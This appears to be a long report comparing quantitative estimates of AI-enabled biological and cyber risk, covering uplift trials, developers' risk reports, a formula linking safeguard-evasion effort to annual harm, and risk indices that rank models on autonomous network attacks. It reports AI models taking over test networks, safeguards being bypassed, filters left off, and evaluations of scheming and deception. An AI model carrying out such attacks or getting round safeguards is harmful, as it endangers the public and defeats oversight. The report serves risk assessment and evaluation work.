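| Cause | Deliberate attack by a lone wolf | Any human cause |
| Condition | An extra 10% of STEM graduates can make a virus, and AI improves attack plans | AI matches the best team of virologists on a test |
| Annual chance, before and after | 0.15% to 1.05% | 0.3% to 1.5% |

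FRI's event requires ten times as many deaths, which makes it rarer, but more kinds of people could cause it. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidents, such as laboratory leaks. AI that coaches amateurs would hardly change the risk of leaks from professional laboratories. The two baselines therefore cover partly different risks, so subtracting 0.15% from 0.3% would not give the risk from states, groups and accidents.

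Righetti's work is not independent of the FRI study. He helped write the study, used its survey as evidence for several of his factors, and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants.

Ratios are a little easier to compare than totals. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success was associated with slightly more than double the risk. In Righetti's model, raising the graduates' success rate alone from 1% to 5% multiplies the risk by about 1.8. Both imply that risk rises much less than success rates do, because part of the risk comes from people who don't need AI's help.

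### How much does practical skill matter?

"Tacit knowledge" means skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If making a virus depends heavily on such skills, a chatbot that only gives written advice can't replace training. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply about how much these skills matter. Some thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses.

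In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and that safety assessments that rely on it may give false reassurance. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and they identify elements of success in technical projects that an AI can describe in words. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged their laboratory guidance accurate. In their view, those models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

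The bomb-maker's case shows that at least one determined amateur could learn difficult practical work, but not what proportion of others would fail, which a modeller needs to know. Brent and McKelvey also need to establish both that the instructions are accurate and that a novice could follow them, and their dialogues didn't test whether a novice could.

Peppin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2024. They found that the available evidence didn't support the popular concern, since getting information is only an early stage of an attack and the later stages require training, materials and a well-equipped laboratory. No study they knew of had measured how better information affects those later stages. They cited estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access, near the bottom of Righetti's range of 23,000 to 405,000.

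The evidence on uplift from AI has weaknesses. OpenAI's 2024 study, with 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift, which doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without publishing full details. The same contractor took part in three of the four studies reviewed, and all four tested AI that is now several generations old.

The dispute is mainly about one number in Righetti's model, the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory, and how far AI can change it. If written advice does little for practical skill and AI raises the graduates' success rate only from 1% to 2%, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.19%, with everything else unchanged. If Brent and McKelvey are right and the success rate reaches 11%, the annual chance rises to 0.47%. Peppin and colleagues' points about materials and later stages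 also apply to the next factor, the share who could carry out the attack.

Hong and colleagues' trial is the most direct evidence, and it supports the view that practical skill matters, at least for novices using the AI of mid-2025. However, it lasted eight weeks, and both Righetti's condition and his estimates of who succeeds involve longer periods. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, no real AI-enabled attack has occurred that could settle the question.

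### Biological models from 2026

As of early October 2026, SaferAI does not appear to have published a biological counterpart to its nine cyber models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied its method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to try to derive minimum safety thresholds that all developers could share. They multiply the marginal risk by an "exposure" factor that depends on how a developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for freely downloadable weights.

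They could fill in illustrative numbers for cyberattacks, but they concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support any numerical limit. Righetti's published numbers don't contradict this. A range as wide as his for expected deaths with AI, where the top is about 250 times the bottom, can help people find out where they disagree, but a regulator could hardly use it to decide whether a company had broken a rule.

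*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates the factors in words. It concludes that more conflict involving smaller powers is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. Readers can use these ratings to rank concerns, but can't multiply them together or compare the result with a limit expressed in deaths.

Newer measurements have also found modest effects. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer had novices use either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to write laboratory plans for reconstructing a virus. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. The comparison with Kimi K3 measures what Beam adds to existing AI, so its baseline differs from Righetti's.

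The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring uplift separately for each kind of attacker and each stage, from finding information to recovering from a failed experiment. Lone attackers gain information but still lack practical skill, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment and so do more with the same information. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter a great deal given what they can already do. Righetti's model divides people only by education and covers only those acting alone, so it would not estimate the risk from organised groups, insiders or states even with precise measurements for its three groups.

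## Estimates by AI developers and government institutes

AI developers know more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how people misuse them, but they rarely turn this knowledge into an estimate of harm. Google DeepMind has published what each stage of a cyberattack costs, and Anthropic has published how much better people plan a biological attack with its models. OpenAI mostly publishes the level of capability a model has reached. None of these is an estimate of expected loss. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped write a formula for expected annual harm, but it has only example inputs so far.

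### What an attack costs, stage by stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AI's main danger in cyberattacks is that it could make expensive stages cheap, so that attackers with small budgets could afford attacks that only well-funded groups manage now. One such stage is finding an unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months. The researchers propose tracking the cost of a fixed "basket" of attacks, as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation.

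To choose the attacks in the basket, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. For example, known hacking groups from over 20 countries had asked Google's Gemini to research published security flaws and make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. These records indicate where attackers try to use AI, but not how much it helps them. The basket contains seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting traffic between two parties, exploiting unknown security flaws, and two ways of attacking websites. SaferAI later drew on the basket for its scenarios.

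Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous cyberattacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. For each stage of an attack, they estimated a range for the working days needed and a range for other expenses, and a second expert reviewed each case or estimated it independently. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

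| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malicious tools) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

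The stage's $525,000 average comes almost entirely from the SolarWinds attack. Without it, the average drops to $16,500. The shares depend less on SolarWinds, but they describe 13 exceptionally damaging attacks, and an ordinary phishing campaign could have quite different bottlenecks.

Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking exercises. It solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the twelve hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40%) and writing malware (30%), and lowest for exploiting flaws (6%). They concluded that AI of that time mainly added speed and scale to attacks. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the results are more outdated than the method.

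### From cheaper attacks to expected losses

Rodriguez and colleagues propose giving each AI model a "cost differential score" and show possible savings in a heatmap of attack types and stages. Calculating an expected loss from these would take several more steps.

A modeller would first have to measure directly how much work an AI saves, for example with a trial comparing how many days people need with and without it. An AI that solves 30% of malware exercises doesn't necessarily save 30% of the work, since the other 70% may contain all the slow parts.

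Weaponisation and reconnaissance together make up 55% of the average total cost of an attack. If AI halved the cost of both, the whole attack would cost about 28% less. If weaponisation alone cost nothing, the saving would still be only 36%.

How attackers would use the saving is much harder to estimate. If a gang with a fixed budget spent the whole saving on extra attacks, it could launch 38% more, and a baseline loss of $10 million would rise to $13.8 million. If the gang kept the saving as profit, the loss would stay at $10 million. The cost framework has no data on how attackers use savings. It also has no baseline number of attackers, success rate or harm per success, so a modeller would have to take those from work like SaferAI's.

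The costs would also need adjusting, because criminals don't earn Google salaries. If their labour is cheaper, equipment and other purchases make up more of the total, so AI that saves labour would save a smaller share of it.

### Anthropic's limit on uplift

Anthropic has tested how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), it gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined in July 2025, although one of them, OpenAI, had run its own study in 2024.

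The threat model behind the trial is an individual or small group with limited resources who tries to make a known weapon. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains these results:

| Group | Average score of the plans | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
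| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Limit for stronger safeguards | | 2.8 |

The result for Opus 4 is too uncertain to show that the model is below the limit. Scores from 50% to 76% correspond to ratios from 2.0 to 3.0, not counting any uncertainty in the internet-only score. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

A limit of this kind also depends heavily on the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, plans must score 70% to reach the limit. If the control group had scored 36%, even perfect plans would have reached a ratio of only 2.78, so no AI could have crossed the limit.

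The ratio also doesn't measure a change in the probability of an attack. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. To use the trial in a model like Righetti's, someone would have to estimate how many people with such plans would notice and correct the errors, and how many could then do the laboratory work.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, and lists Opus 4's result instead. It now runs the trial only on models below the frontier, to decide whether weaker safeguards are enough, and uses cheaper automated tests for the rest. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, since another trial would not change those on a model that already has the stronger ones. However, the uplift figure therefore describes an older system, and risk modellers would most want one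 for the newest.

### Risk Reports in words

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that consider safeguards as well as capabilities. The first covers four threats, and Anthropic rates each in words. The ratings are "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage by AI systems, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. The four threats do not include cyberattacks by people using AI.

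Some of Anthropic's reasoning uses numbers. For sabotage, it prioritises cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but it gives no baseline likelihood. For biological weapons, it cites Righetti's model as preliminary evidence that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack, but it doesn't adopt his numbers or offer its own.

Anthropic gives one figure that a modeller could use for attackers' access to the AI. In an earlier assessment, it expected that highly effective ways around its filters would be public on at most 10% to 20% of days. By February it knew of none that had become public since May 2025. Multiplying the risk without filters by 10% to 20% would be wrong, because Anthropic thinks a novice would need the AI's help for weeks or months, so a single day of access might be of little use.

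"Marginal" risk here means the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, rather than the risk with AI minus the risk without it. If five companies offered equally dangerous models, each could truthfully call its own marginal risk small. Anthropic therefore also considers the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. For biological weapons, it gives the same rating on both measures.

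The second Risk Report followed on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also revised its February judgement on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. The February rating had assumed working filters, but the filters had been off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the error had gone unnoticed. With a numerical model, Anthropic could have corrected that input and published the size of the change in risk, whereas ratings in words show outsiders only its direction.

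The August report contains a formula for misalignment risk. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic divides expected catastrophic harm into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic then splits each part into roughly three factors: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely that harm is to go unprevented. For known misalignment, the likelihood is high because Anthropic has seen examples, but the amount of harm and the chance of it going unprevented are both low.

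This assessment is structured like a risk model, but its factors are rated in words instead of numbers. Two factors rated "low" would reduce the risk a hundredfold if "low" means one in ten, or a millionfold if it means one in a thousand. Many of the ratings also depend on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If that claim is wrong, several factors increase at once.

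Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) assesses uplift in cyberattacks by how far AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth, using real cases from December 2025 to August 2026. These categories could help a modeller decide which risk factors to change, though the cases include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

### What OpenAI's levels leave out

In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company counts a model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework if it can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions that have real-world effects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the higher level, "Critical", and either is enough:

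- without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and develop working exploits for them;
- given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. It had also broken out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account, using previously unknown flaws.

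This is strong evidence of a technical ability, but the definitions do not quantify "many" or "hardened". More importantly for a risk model, they omit all other risk factors, including the number of attackers and the harm per successful attack. The framework's $100 billion damage figure gives the size of the feared harm but not its probability. The announcement includes no estimate of expected loss, with or without safeguards. OpenAI concludes only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

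GovAI's worm model requires an input that is missing, the share of individual hackers who could develop an elite exploit with the AI's help. OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities and then restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. To estimate Astra's effect on worm attacks, a modeller would need to know how many malicious hackers could get past that restriction and how much of Astra's ability they would then have.

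OpenAI's safeguard figures are of limited use for estimating risk, because a refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once 59% of the time. The true figure could be far lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring.

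### Turning safeguard strength into annual harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the effort needed to evade an AI model's safeguards and converting it into expected annual harm. Three of the paper's six authors are from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper describes a hypothetical developer and considers only novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

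Paid testers try to get the AI to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes them. To include account bans, the developer adds the time that each ban would have cost. The model then uses this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected annual harm, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm per success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths.

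Safeguards change only p(t), by delaying the attacker:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who can make Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. Getting around safeguards takes another E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later. The uplift is R with the safeguarded AI minus R with no AI. The paper's printed formula for the no-AI case contains the success curve for AI without safeguards. This is apparently a misprint, since with that formula the uplift could never be positive.

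In the following invented example, there are 10 attempts a year, a success causes $1 billion in harm, and attackers lose two-thirds of their time to the safeguards:

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
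| Average | | 0.35% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Expected annual harm | | $35 million | $410 million | $80 million |

Someone who spends nine months with the safeguarded AI makes only three months' progress, which lowers their chance of success from 20% to 5%. The safeguards reduce the uplift by 88%, from $375 million a year to $45 million.

The result depends on several assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false. For instance, they hold the number of attempts fixed, whereas Righetti assumes that people become more willing to try when they expect to succeed. If the safeguarded AI led to 50% more attempts in the example, annual harm would be $120 million and the uplift would nearly double to $85 million. Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that each attempt is independent. They call the model a "toy" with highly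 uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

Clymer and colleagues also used the model to simulate the sudden discovery of a way around all the safeguards, a use that depends less on the exact total. With their example inputs, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices need time to complete an attack. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would stay below the limit. This plan would fail for attacks that take only days, which Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

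A government institute helped write this method, but it is not a government estimate of the risk from any real system. The UK institute's own trends report covers capabilities, and the European Commission's Code of Practice leaves risk estimates to the companies. It is unclear whether any US or EU body has published a comparable calculation.

### What outsiders can check

| Work | Formula | Inputs | Ranges | Outside comments |
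|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Shares of cost; none for harm | Average costs; unpublished test exercises | Experts gave ranges, but the paper lists averages | None in the paper |
| Anthropic, uplift trial | Ratio of average scores | Average scores | Yes, for the groups with AI | Deloitte graded the plans |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | For misalignment only, since August | Test results and arguments, partly redacted | Verbal ratings | METR reviewed one section of the first report |
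| OpenAI, Critical level | None | Definitions and test results | None for harm | None in the announcement |
| Clymer and colleagues | Yes, with an online calculator | Examples only | Users can vary the inputs | None in the paper |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, saw unpublished material when it examined Anthropic's February assessment of automated research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low", though the risk could still be very low. Righetti's reviewers, by contrast, gave their own probabilities and death tolls, so readers can see how much their estimates differed from his and on which quantity.

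Developers have good reasons to keep some inputs private. Public exercises can end up in an AI's training data and make its scores meaningless. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench and built an internal test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Publishing details of biological attacks could help an attacker. Neither reason prevents a developer from publishing how many attackers it expects, how often it thinks they would try, or what probability it means by "low".

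## Indices that score successive AI models

A risk index combines the results of several tests into one score for each AI model, so readers can compare models released months apart. Booz Allen's index covers hacking, while organisations in China and the United States publish broader ones.

### Building an index

The first step in building an index is choosing the tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, ran the same sets of hacking tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra. One set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on this set rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenge.

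Irregular reports these results separately, and combining them into an index would require choosing weights. With equal weights for the four difficulty levels, Sol scores 11.5 and Astra 33, or 2.9 times as much. Astra would score 4.5 times as much as Sol if only the easy challenges counted, but would show no improvement over Sol if only the elite ones did.

Tests with different units also need a common scale, usually 0 to 100. Some indices use the percentage of tasks solved. Others set the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 100, so adding a model can change the other models' scores. For example, if three models get 40, 60 and 80 points on a test, the one with 60 points scores 50. If a fourth model then gets 100 points, that score drops to 33.

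Some builders then adjust for safeguards, such as how often the AI refuses harmful requests. Finally, they repeat the same tests on each new model.

### How the formula decides the ranking

Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, and model B scores 60 and 30. A higher safety score means better safeguards.

| Rule | A | B | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 80 | 60 | A |
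| Capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100 | 32 | 42 | B |
| Average of capability and (100 − safety) | 60 | 65 | B |
| The same average, with 70% of the weight on capability | 68 | 63 | A |
| The product in the second row, after rescaling capability so that 50 becomes 0 | 24 | 14 | A |

The two models are the same in every row. In the last row, rescaling cuts A's capability from 80 to 60 and B's from 60 to 20, which reverses their order, even though the choice of zero point can look like a technical detail.

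The product treats a safety score of 60 as if the safeguards removed 60% of the AI's dangerous ability, but a refusal rate doesn't measure that. If an attacker can bypass all the safeguards, or remove them from a model with public weights, A is more dangerous by 80 to 60. Capability alone is therefore a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do, though an adjusted score may be better for ordinary users.

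### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen published its first ranking on 2 September 2026. The index is the average of two scores:

Cyber Weapon Index = (Vulnerability Research Score + Kill Chain Attainment Score) ÷ 2

For the first score, the AI looks for flaws in compiled software without the readable source code. One test uses a small program with a planted flaw. The other uses a large, real software library of a widely used type, with a subtle flaw that nobody had reported.

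For the second score, the AI attacks a company-style network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. It makes some attempts with a stolen employee login and some without. Booz Allen gives points for progress through seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, or gathering information about the network;
2. initial access;
3. foothold, a stable presence inside;
4. credential access, which means obtaining more logins;
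5. privilege escalation;
6. lateral movement;
7. the objective, usually administrator control of the whole network.

Booz Allen doesn't say in the original report how many points each stage is worth. The total can't depend only on the furthest stage reached, because Claude Opus 4.8 got no further than credential access and scored 50, while GLM-5.2 reached the objective and scored 47. The difference probably reflects how reliably each model reached each stage. If each stage were worth a seventh of the points, a model that reached credential access in every attempt would score 57, while one that took over the network in one attempt out of five and stopped at initial access in the rest would score 43.

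Booz Allen tested 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. Each one controlled a real attacking computer and typed commands one at a time, with no supporting software. These are the top ten and two of the others:

| Rank | AI model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Objective | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Objective | 49 |
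| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Objective | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Objective | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |
| 8 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | Lateral movement | 34 |
| 9 | Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 | Foothold | 33 |
| 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | Lateral movement | 23 |
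| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | None | 4 |

Four models reached the objective at least once, but Booz Allen judges only Mythos capable of carrying out the whole attack. Mythos took control of the network in every attempt with a stolen login, and it was the only model to take control without one.

Mythos would lead under any weighting of the two scores, but the order below it depends heavily on weighting them equally. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 both score 38, but on the kill chain alone Muse Spark would be second and Kimi K3 eighth. Sanabria (2026) says in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic criminals still do well with flaws that are years old, which is a reason to put less weight on finding new ones. This argument is weaker for a state that needs to get into well-defended targets.

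The vulnerability scores are also hard to interpret. The eight models ranked 11th to 18th all scored zero, although Booz Allen reports that models of every kind did almost perfectly on the planted flaw. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out another inconsistency, which is that Booz Allen says nine frontier models all scored zero on the genuine flaw but then says Anthropic's frontier models identified it.

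### When supporting software changes the result

Booz Allen also tested Claude Sonnet with an attack harness, software that connects an AI to hacking tools, records its progress and helps it recover from errors. With the harness, Sonnet rivalled Mythos. The Next Web identifies the Sonnet model as Sonnet 5, which had scored 13 without the harness.

This result is the report's most important for estimating risk, because attackers can use a harness. The ranking compares models under equal conditions, but it can badly underestimate what a low-ranked model could do in practice. Booz Allen didn't test Chinese or openly downloadable models with optimised harnesses, so it isn't known whether they would improve as much.

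Refusals also affect the scores. When the instructions called for stealth, OpenAI's general model refused an attack task that its version for cybersecurity work carried out. A low kill-chain score can therefore mean that an AI was unable to attack or that it refused to. Suppose an AI scores 60 for vulnerability research and 70 for the kill chain, for an index of 65. If its developer then blocks all attack requests, the kill-chain score falls to 0 and the index to 30, but the AI is just as capable as before for someone who gets around the block.

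Sanabria's main criticism is that the costs are missing. An attack that requires tens of thousands of dollars of computing might deter many criminals, even if the AI always succeeds. He also assumes the network had no security controls or active defenders, but Booz Allen describes it as defended and fitted with intrusion-detection sensors. Booz Allen doesn't say whether anyone responded to the alerts.

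### The addendum and the October edition

A week after the first ranking, Booz Allen issued an addendum with tests of newer models. The report now includes both sets of results, with a note that the new rankings replace the old ones where indicated. The main change was the addition of GPT-6 Astra. According to Sanabria's reading of the charts, Astra joined Mythos in completing the attack reliably, and three other models completed it occasionally.

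By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) had grown to 30 models. Claude Opus 5 came first and took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login. Booz Allen doesn't say how many attempts there were, which matters because an AI that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in five out of five attempts about a third of the time.

| Edition | Models that reliably complete the attack | Highest Chinese kill-chain score | Highest US kill-chain score |
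|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 1 of 18 | 47 | 86 |
| 28 October | 3 of 30 | 70 | 86 |

The October figure in the second column is the number of models that Booz Allen says have reached "autonomous frontier capability", which seems to be the same standard. In September, Booz Allen predicted that most models would reach that standard within six months. Readers will be able to check this prediction only if Booz Allen keeps testing the original 18 models, since adding stronger models to the list could also raise the share.

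If Opus 5 took over the network every time and still scored no more than the US high of 86, the score must depend on something besides the outcome, and Booz Allen doesn't explain what. The Chinese gain is easier to interpret. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 70, and because people can run it on their own computers, no provider can monitor or block what they do with it.

The October edition also marks models that refused to attack, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, when Booz Allen lacked special permission from the provider. This helps readers, but it makes some comparisons over time impossible. For example, Grok-4.5 came second in September with a kill-chain score of 55, but its successor's refusal does not show whether the newer model is better at hacking.

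### Booz Allen's commercial interest

Booz Allen sells protection against the attacks it measures. In the same press release as the index, Booz Allen (2026) announced Guile, a product for defending networks against autonomous AI. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, Guile plants decoys that lead an attacking AI away from important systems. The company says coordinated methods of this kind cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified the figure.

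Booz Allen also recommends legally binding deadlines for infrastructure operators to show that they can withstand AI attacks, which would probably increase demand for its services. None of this shows that the scores are wrong. The company describes the results as "independently verified", but it means that it checks network logs rather than relying on the AI's own account. An outside group would need the network, the test programs and the scoring rules to reproduce the ranking.

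### Two indices from China

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, monitors models from 15 developers for risks in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a Risk Index for each domain. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first edition, which covers the third quarter of 2025.

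The highest Risk Index recorded so far rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure tracks the highest score to date, it cannot fall, so it doesn't reflect the decline in the cyber, biological and chemical indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models after their initial rise.

Safeguards evidently affect scores in this index a lot, since OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families scored consistently low in all four domains. Anthropic's models lead Booz Allen's ranking, which doesn't lower scores for safeguards. The two indices cover different generations of Claude, but they would probably score the same generation differently too.

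Concordia AI also compares models without choosing a formula to combine their scores. A model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. In the earlier example, A and B are both on the frontier, because A is more capable and B has a lower safety score. A third model with capability 50 and safety 40 would not be on it, because B is more capable and has a lower safety score. Most of the models on Concordia AI's frontier are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

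The safety score still depends on which test the builder picks. On SciKnowEval, a test of harmful questions in biology and related sciences, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio, another such test.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones instead of giving them a composite score, using a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A "red line" marks an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line" marks an early warning of one. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A model in the red zone should not go ahead until its developer has reduced the risk.

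Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025:

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
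| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The laboratory found every model green for cyber offence at about the time that Concordia AI reported a record cyber index. Both findings can be right, because a model's score can rise without leaving the green zone. If the yellow line were at 80, for example, a score could rise 31%, from 42 to 55, and remain well inside the green zone. Developers can use the zones to decide what to do, but the zones don't show movement between the lines. The laboratory separately reported that newer models' safety scores were gradually declining for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

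According to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, its current edition, F1.5, uses newer models and benchmarks. Because both changed, a difference in results between editions doesn't by itself show that AI became more or less dangerous.

### Scoring behaviour instead of ability

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index that mostly measures how AI models behave. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains the method. The index is the average of six test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. The tests cover:

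- answering virology questions that could help an attacker;
- giving in to attempts to get around safeguards;
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions;
- giving false answers under pressure;
- deception in text-based scenarios;
- deliberate harm in text adventure games.

In the first ranking, from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest frontier model, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's separate capability rankings but came ninth for safety.

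Each test counts for a sixth of the index. If an AI became 30 points worse on the virology test, its index would rise by only 5 points, and a 30-point drop in its overconfidence about exam questions would cancel that rise. For someone worried about biological attacks, the virology result alone is therefore a better guide than the index. None of the six tests measures hacking skill, so the index wouldn't record the change that Booz Allen's index is designed to detect.

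In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), expert reviewers grade companies' efforts to manage risks, not individual AI models, so a company's grade can improve while its newest AI becomes better at hacking. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company received a grade above C− for "existential safety".

### Reading a change in the score

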